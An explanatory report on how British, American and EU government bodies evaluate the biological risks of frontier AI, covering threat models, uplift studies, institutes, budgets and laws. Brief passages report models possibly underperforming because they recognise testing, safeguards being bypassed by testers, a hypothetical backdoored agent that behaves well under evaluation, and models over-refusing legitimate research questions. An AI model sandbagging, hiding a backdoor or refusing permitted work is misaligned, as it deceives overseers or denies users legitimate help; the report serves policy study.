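# How governments and international bodies take part in evaluating the biological risks of frontier AI

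## What is evaluated, and why governments are involved

A biological risk evaluation tests whether an AI model would make it easier for someone to cause serious harm with a disease agent or a toxin. The models tested are frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Much of what makes such a model useful to a vaccine laboratory would also make it useful to an attacker. Developers therefore test their models before releasing them to the public (pre-deployment evaluation), and government institutes in Britain and the United States, both set up in late 2023, now take part.

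Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to give the model to people who want to build a biological weapon and see how far they get. Evaluators test pieces of the problem and reason from one piece to the next:

1. Threat model: who might cause harm, by what general route, and which step could the AI make easier?
2. Capability: can the model do the tasks that this step involves?
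3. Uplift: do people do those tasks better with the model than with what they already have, such as the internet?
4. Safeguards: how much of that help gets past the refusals, filters and access limits on the released product?
5. Remaining risk: given all this, how much more likely or more severe has a real attack become?

### From threat model to remaining risk

Choosing a threat model takes judgement, because no test of an AI can supply one. Analysts mostly work with two. In the first, a chatbot guides a novice through steps that used to need an expert. In the second, a specialised biological design tool lets a capable group make something more harmful than it otherwise could. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes both. How to interpret a result depends on the threat model, since a study of beginners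 reveals almost nothing about trained virologists.

Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, argues that the US government's testers should first pick the outcomes that matter most, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. Running dozens of expensive tests for every sort of biological mishap, which is roughly what Hopkins sees companies doing, would be hard to sustain and could pull attention toward smaller dangers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) was harsher, objecting to policies that mandate tests without theoretical validity. It called for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls.

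Capability tests produce the most numbers, and those numbers are the easiest to overinterpret. On a private question set that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses, a model first beat biology PhD holders in 2024, and frontier models have since pulled far ahead. But the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests of eight AI companies and found that the publicly described benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, had all saturated quickly, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

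A low score is in principle more informative, because a model that cannot answer the questions can hardly coach anyone through the work. But a model may also score low because it refuses to answer, which is why evaluators ask developers for a helpful-only version, one with its refusals reduced or removed. It may also score low because it recognises that it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that this, rather than weaker biology knowledge, explains a dip in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

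Uplift is measured by comparison, and a well-run study can establish how much difference one model made to one group of people on one task. Applying the result to a later model, or to people with more time or better training, takes further argument. The participants are also volunteers doing harmless stand-in work, so their motivation and obstacles differ from an attacker's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the evidence on uplift so far as ambiguous, uneven and specific to particular stages of the work.

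Safeguard test results are hard to interpret, whether an attack succeeds or fails. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though the expert time this took rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The institute also warns that a successful attack may not indicate risk, since the answer the model should have withheld may be wrong, or useless to a novice. A failed attack shows only that those testers could not get past the safeguard in the time they spent. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and that current evaluations concentrate on the model itself and largely leave out access controls and the monitoring of use after release.

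Someone has to estimate the remaining risk from all of this, and the estimate depends on facts that tests of the model don't measure, such as how many people intend to cause harm and whether DNA suppliers check their customers. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, treats society-wide measures as a complement to technical safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments, finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall level of biological and chemical risk. It also reports that major developers released some models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. People can easily mistake this precaution, taken without proof, for a finding that the models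 are dangerous.

### Why biology is harder to test than cybersecurity

Cyberattacks happen on computers, so an evaluator can test a model's ability to carry them out almost directly, by seeing whether it can break into a simulated company network. Someone who wants to cause biological harm must still obtain materials, find equipment and get procedures to work in a real laboratory, and a test on a computer includes none of these steps. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* discusses this contrast at length.

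SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI, expects dangerous capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. This makes it hard to write a threshold into policy. SecureBio tracks progress with an index that combines several benchmarks into one score. A higher score cannot by itself prove that a non-expert has become more dangerous in a messy physical laboratory, because the model might only have become better at structured tests. The index's steady rise is mainly a reason to fund slower studies that might show whether non-experts have become more dangerous.

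### The three kinds of test

The cheapest evaluations use questions and computer tasks. A model answers multiple-choice or written questions, or works as an agent, using software tools to finish a longer job. Evaluators can run the same set on the next model, so scores are easy to compare over time, at least until models score near the maximum. In some versions, people do the tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who worked through written and multiple-choice problems over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and had programmed in Python, typically did one longer coding or agentic task each. The study measures uplift across eight benchmarks, but every task is done on a computer.

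Laboratory studies with people get closer to the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned novices to work with either language models or the internet on five tasks that together imitate a longer laboratory workflow. The trial ran for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An ethics board approved the protocol, the researchers registered the trial before it started, and a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publication before authorising it. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a representative on that board, but funders had no authority over the design.

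Safeguard tests measure whether the protective measures work, and a good test counts both the dangerous questions a model answers and the legitimate ones it refuses. SecureBio's test BioTIER has a set of prompts for each type of error. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the models that scored best at refusing dangerous questions did worse at permitting legitimate ones, mostly because they refused those close to the boundary of risk. Refusals also hinder researchers. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of the biosecurity literature and giving up after nearly every model refused.

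A safeguard test can also be either general or specific to biology, a distinction made in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A biological evaluation needs both kinds of test, because a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards also defeats the biological ones.

The Frontier Model Forum explains in its taxonomy of biological evaluations that many capability tests take place after a model is trained but before the developer adds safeguards, and that safeguard tests come afterwards. If evaluators mix the two, they can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Some newer models score below older models in the same family on SecureBio's index for this reason. Readers of any published score therefore first need to know which version of the model was tested.

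### Why bring governments in

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now UK AISI, gives the UK government's case against leaving all of this to companies, which could in principle do it themselves or hire independent evaluators. The government said that companies' safety research followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Evaluations that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which the government argued only governments could bring.

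That argument about knowledge is especially strong in biology. Some of what is known about who has tried to make a biological weapon, how far they got and what stopped them is classified, and a company without access to it has to base its threat model on public cases. Governments employ people with the necessary clearance, and they own laboratories equipped for dangerous agents, which few AI companies have. The United States pools such resources through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among its participants, and gives a total of more than ten agencies by May 2026. However, the number of agencies does not guarantee that biologists are involved. Hopkins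 urges the government to hire people who know both AI and biology, and not to leave biosecurity evaluations to generalists.

A government can also act on what it learns by tightening the screening of DNA orders, preparing health services or restricting a product, whereas an independent evaluator can mostly just warn and publish. Governments can examine models whose developers have not invited evaluation. A British minister promised Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). And a decision about how much risk a whole population should bear needs some public authority behind it. The institute's founding paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations" but ruled out certifying any system as safe or taking responsibility for release decisions.

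These advantages apply mainly to the first and last steps, setting out the threat model and judging the remaining risk. A good company or university group may run the tests in between just as well, although UK AISI's work on safeguards is evidence that a government team can compete on these tests.

### Reasons for caution

Each additional party that holds a model's dangerous answers adds another way for them to leak. Publication carries a similar risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) tries to balance openness against information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, and attention hazards, where a report draws the wrong people's attention to a possibility they might have overlooked.

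Testing also takes time. The Cambridge trial ran for eight weeks, and in 2026 only about two months separated Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model from the public release of another model, Fable. A laboratory study that began when a model was ready could easily finish after a newer one had been released.

Fable is also an example of a government using its power without a settled procedure. Officials feared that users could bypass the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and they raised this concern through informal channels. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio, which recounts the episode, fears that officials would improvise in the same way over a biological capability, where the evidence would be harder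 to interpret.

Political decisions can determine which evaluation results the public sees. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had directed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the president's latest executive order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported blocking of reports and the reported removal of two CAISI leaders. That month the White House also finalised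 a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Legitimacy was a reason to involve the government in evaluations, and much of it is lost when outsiders cannot read the results.

Government testers may also have other jobs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI the task of evaluating biosecurity risks. It also assigns CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to work for US dominance of international AI standards. Britain has mixed its aims too, announcing its institute's security focus in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. This doesn't prove that anyone has distorted a result, but it gives other countries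 a good reason to ask for the evaluation method along with the score.

### The founding and renaming of the two institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within about a week of each other. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the House of Lords dated 2 November, Donelan (2023) explained that the government's existing Frontier AI Taskforce would become the new institute. The institute's founding paper came out the same day. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart on 1 November, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce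 to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would develop standards and test environments and coordinate with the British institute.

Both changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British body would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, in partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its founding paper, where biased outputs were among the early priorities.

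On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. The shift was smaller for biology than the names suggest, since Lutnick's statement listed biosecurity among the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI would evaluate.

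In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the British institute's parent department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake that would take time and energy just as the old department was becoming established.

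## Choosing which government bodies to work with

No government body combines skill at testing AI models, knowledge of biological weapons, a laboratory fit for dangerous agents and the power to act on a bad result. Whoever organises an evaluation therefore has to bring several bodies together and decide which of them leads. The main candidates in the United States, Britain and the European Union differ widely:

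| Body | Biological expertise | Cleared staff and laboratories | Budget and models tested | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Small; borrows from other agencies | Can test in classified settings; no laboratory for dangerous agents | About $10 million a year; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | None; developers take part voluntarily |
| TRAINS member agencies (US) | Strong in some, absent in others | Many cleared staff; some high-containment laboratories | Members' own budgets; join CAISI's tests | Differs by agency; the taskforce has none |
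| National laboratories such as Los Alamos (US) | Strong in research | Cleared staff and working biology laboratories | Mainly Energy Department money; individual studies | None |
| UK AISI | Its own chemistry and biology testers | Vetted staff; relies on partners for dangerous agents | Roughly $80 million a year; more than 30 models by late 2025 | None |
| UK defence and health laboratories | Strong | Cleared staff and the highest-containment laboratories | Own budgets; support UK AISI | Can prepare a response to an outbreak, but cannot restrict a model |
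| EU AI Office | Mostly contracted from outside | No biological laboratory | About €9 million for outside help on several risks; power to evaluate models since August 2026 | Can demand access, impose fines and order a model off the market |

### CAISI

An American developer normally starts with CAISI. Its 2025 mandate made it industry's main government contact for testing, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total covers every subject CAISI tests, including cybersecurity, so it is a poor guide to how much biology testing CAISI has done. It also isn't comparable with Britain's count of models, because one model may account for several evaluations.

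CAISI's budget is usually given as $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that figure in May 2026 by adding the year's $10 million appropriation to $5 million from a federal technology fund, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. An Associated Press story from November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart gets.

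IFP estimated that even a limited CAISI, running basic evaluations, would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The president requested $27 million in the 2027 budget. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it.

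CAISI's funding has critics on both left and right. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left group Third Way, wants at least $100 million a year. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that CAISI lacks a statutory basis and proper funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre at $67–155 million a year. For biology, the shortage probably affects CAISI's speed more than its expertise, which it can borrow. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical and biological tests with the departments of Homeland Security or Energy, but somebody still has to run them on each new model and review the results.

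CAISI also works with outside organisations. SecureBio briefed CAISI staff working on standards for biology, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risk made through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its biological work use the older name.

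It is harder to say who runs CAISI. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) names Chris Fall as his successor. Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could politicise findings on subjects such as bioweapons.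 The more immediate problem for a developer is that an agreement with the Commerce Department may no longer determine who sees the results or acts on them.

### The TRAINS agencies and the national laboratories

CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, so a developer can usually reach the other member agencies through CAISI. According to NIST, members lend expertise, equipment and resources, develop evaluation methods together and carry out joint risk assessments. The taskforce covers chemical and biological security along with many other subjects, including nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

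Several of the taskforce's founding members contribute mainly computing expertise. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Department's digital and AI office can help test a model's hacking ability, but they are unlikely sources of expertise in virology. The only health body among the founders was the National Institutes of Health, which mostly funds and conducts research. The founders did not include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would have to deal with an outbreak in people, or the Department of Agriculture, which would have to deal with one in livestock. The taskforce has since grown, but NIST does not name the new members. A developer should therefore ask which agencies will take part in its evaluation and whether they will send biologists.

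The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, again unnamed, into the taskforce. These institutions are unusual in having research biologists, working laboratories and staff with security clearances in one place. Los Alamos, best known for nuclear weapons, also has a bioscience division and agreed in 2024 to study with OpenAI how AI affects people's laboratory work. Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee, in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is to house a fully automated microbiology laboratory under a $47 million government contract. Evaluators might be able to use an automated laboratory to check whether a model's instructions for harmless work are correct, separately from whether a beginner could follow them.

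The national laboratories cannot restrict a model, and a laboratory study takes months. The laboratories are best used for a few questions that a computer test cannot settle.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and has kept publishing. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. The government has an interest in making this claim, but the gap in budgets makes it believable. By then the institute had spent two years testing in fields including chemistry and biology, and it was working with companies to fix the weaknesses it found. It is probably the strongest government partner available for a test of safeguards.

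The UK AI Security Institute has no laboratory for dangerous agents, but it can call on public bodies that have them. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the institute's partner on chemical and biological weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency, which deals with outbreaks, both have laboratories at Porton Down in southern England that can handle the most dangerous pathogens. A developer would normally reach them through the institute, which can turn their advice into test questions for a model without revealing classified information.

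Companies that sell in Europe cannot decline to deal with the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The office has few biologists of its own, and in 2025 it sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help across several kinds of risk, including chemical and biological risk. A developer might still go to CAISI or UK AISI first for the quality of their testing, then use the results to answer the AI Office's questions.

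### What the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains the fullest statement of what the administration wants CAISI to do about biology. Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, goes through the provisions one by one. CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that understand biological risk. It is to build and update evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions. It is also to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about testing.

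The plan also has CAISI examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Hopkins warns that a hostile state could build an AI agent that behaves well during a biosecurity evaluation and later gives a scientist instructions for something far more dangerous than the scientist asked for. Separately, the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to order DNA from suppliers that check both sequences and customers, and it gives the White House science office the job of getting suppliers to share data about suspicious buyers.

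None of this is binding. IFP points out that the plan recommends actions to agencies without legally requiring them, and Pannu told Congress that no federal law requires companies to report their safety results to CAISI. Speaking for the government, Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

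The president's later executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives other agencies the lead. It has the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST. The order does not mention biology. A model that was remarkable at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the definition, although in practice the strongest general models tend to be good at both. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA's. This matters a good deal for biology, because the order gives no other agency the job of evaluating biological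 risks.

### Whether pandemics should come first

Hopkins argues for putting pandemic-level risks first partly because broad testing is expensive, which is hard to dispute on a budget of $10 million a year. It also cites severity, since a contagious agent can keep spreading long after its release, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. A short list of severe outcomes lets evaluators discard any test whose score could not change their estimate of pandemic risk.

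Hopkins says little about what the narrowing leaves out. Attacks on crops and livestock would get lower priority, although the government is worried enough about them that an adviser from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Health Security testified on the subject in February 2026 (*Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, 2026). Toxins would also get lower priority, as would diseases that do not spread easily between people, such as anthrax, which killed five Americans in the 2001 letter attacks.

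More fundamentally, ranking risks by outcome alone ignores how likely each one is. Smaller attacks are probably within reach of more people. If AI does start to help novices, the first real evidence may come from a kind of attack that a programme focused first on pandemics had decided not to study. This is less of a problem for tests of general laboratory skill, because much of that skill is common to many kinds of work, so the results are relevant to both large and small attacks.

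If CAISI puts pandemics first, it should also test some specialised biological models, which are trained on data such as DNA sequences and could make the worst outcomes worse. Evo 2, the largest such model when Hopkins wrote, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is small by frontier standards, but its training data may give it more worrying biological abilities than a chatbot has. Hopkins thinks very few such models would merit a government evaluation. Pannu, who works at the same centre as Hopkins and carried out Evo 2's safety evaluation, said in December 2025 that biological models had not received the testing that CAISI gives to language models. Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI define which capabilities of biological models are of concern, and to have it revise the list at least every six months.

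CAISI should probably spend its own money on pandemic risks first and leave the wider range of biological risks to others. Companies already run broad tests. If a developer's results concern agriculture or toxins, it can ask CAISI to pass them to an agency responsible for those threats, which might otherwise never see them.

### A procedure for choosing

A good first step is to write down the question in a form that someone could use to make a decision. For example, would the model help people without laboratory training finish work that used to need an expert? This question identifies the people of concern and suggests what to compare, whereas an agency can do little with "Is this model dangerous?"

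Next, list the expertise and clearance that the question requires, and only then look for bodies that have them. The needs differ a good deal:

- Checking a threat model against what is known of real attempts takes cleared analysts, from TRAINS agencies or from British defence.
- Testing what a model can do on a computer takes biologists and AI engineers working together, and much of it needs no clearance. CAISI and UK AISI are the obvious choices.
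- Finding out whether people do better in a laboratory takes suitable premises, volunteers, ethical approval and several months. A national laboratory can provide most of this, and so can a university or company under contract.
- Attacking safeguards takes people who do it constantly. Here UK AISI has the longest public record.

The next step is to check for conflicts of interest, which can bias a body for or against a developer. A laboratory may depend on the company it is testing. Los Alamos, for instance, has an arrangement to use OpenAI's models in its own research. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Tests bought from outside need the same check, since Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. An agency can also be hostile to a developer. The Defense Department, a founding member of TRAINS, effectively blacklisted Anthropic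 in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. None of these conflicts proves that a result is wrong. It is usually enough to disclose them, keep the people concerned away from the final judgement and have a second body review the result. Excluding everyone with a link to a developer would go too far, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so while working for one.

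Finally, a developer should name a lead agency in writing. The lead should collect the other agencies' questions, remove duplicates, and send the developer one set of requests and one set of findings. In the United States this should normally be CAISI, which already chairs TRAINS, and in Britain it should normally be UK AISI. A developer working with both countries will have two leads, and should ask them to agree on which tests each will run.

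Officials outside the lead agency can still act against a model. Sexton reports that the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's Fable model after another company warned officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The written arrangement should therefore also list the officials who could restrict the model, and the lead agency should brief them before release, including on the weaknesses the evaluators already know about.

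## Agreeing the terms: voluntary agreements, executive orders and laws

Once a developer has chosen its partners, they have to agree on their obligations to each other. In the United States they do this mostly by voluntary agreement. The European Union and several American states have binding laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks. None of these laws requires a government test of every new model before release.

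| Arrangement | Who has to act | What they do, and by when | Binding? | Biology covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Give access before and after release; no public deadlines | No | Probably, through CAISI's mandate |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026 | On agencies only | No |
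| Framework under the order | Developers that take part | Give up to 30 days' access; other terms unpublished | Officially no | No public sign of it |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Assess risks, use outside evaluators, report to the AI Office by release | The Act is; signing the code is optional | Yes, by name |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, by name |
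| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo yearly independent audits, from 2028 | Yes | Probably |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency, and auditors | Designate verification organisations by January 2028; open an auditor registry by January 2029 | Yes | Depends on how the state applies them |

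### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also collaborate on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

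On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluating models before release, assessing them afterwards and doing other research. It says developers "frequently" supply helpful-only versions, so the agreements apparently do not always require them to.

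Neither announcement gives a notice period, a minimum time for testing or a penalty for leaving. Neither mentions biology, although the 2026 one refers to national security risks in general. The agreements probably cover biology anyway, since the commerce secretary's statement and the Action Plan both list it among CAISI's tasks. A developer or agency that wants a biological evaluation should still have biology named in the agreement. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that CAISI needs to define and publish what it is testing for, "not just who it's testing with".

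The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 round added three more companies, but not Meta.

CAISI's own position was weak. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI was told to take down the May announcement shortly after posting it, while the White House was working out its executive order. Taking down the announcement did not itself cancel any contract, but it was another sign that CAISI might not be in charge.

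### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency until 1 August to set up the classified cyber tests that determine which models are "covered", and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

The order sketches how a developer would use the framework:

1. While a model is still in development, the company can ask the government whether it counts as covered.
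2. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The company and the government together choose which trusted partners get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

In the White House text, the 30-day period in the second step ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for publishing no criteria for choosing those partners and for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

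None of these steps involves biology, but an evaluator could use the same 30 days to run biological tests on a model that qualifies because of its cyber capabilities, if the terms of access allow it. Under the order, access will be subject to restrictions on use, so a developer willing to allow such tests should make sure those restrictions do not rule them out.

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for its release, and the non-profit Protect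 Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things that outsiders did not know.

The framework could therefore extend to biology, but the available evidence suggests that it does not. In July, while OpenAI was in talks about the framework, its head of global affairs described it as government testing of the most capable models "on cyber" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished version in the same way. Until a published text shows otherwise, anyone planning a biological evaluation should assume that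 the framework does not provide for one and rely on a CAISI agreement.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning those large enough to affect the whole European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the chapter relevant to biological risks, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

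The code requires signatories to always examine four risks, including the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases.

The code's rule on outside evaluation is the most specific of those discussed here. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it itself. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. After release, the company must give suitable outside evaluators free access so that they can keep studying the model.

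The second exception could matter a good deal in biology, because few organisations have both the expertise and the security that such tests need. A developer that starts looking a month before launch may find them all busy. The code also does not require the outside evaluator to be a government body. A company could comply by using a non-profit or a contractor, without involving anyone who has seen classified evidence about real attempts to make biological weapons.

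### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must say how far they use outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

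New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Lehane treats the three laws as closely aligned, so Illinois will probably also require developers to cover biological risk in their frameworks.

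Lehane describes the Illinois audit requirement as independent verification of key disclosures. Such an audit is not a biological evaluation, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran the virology test it promised, on the date it gave, without judging whether the test was good.

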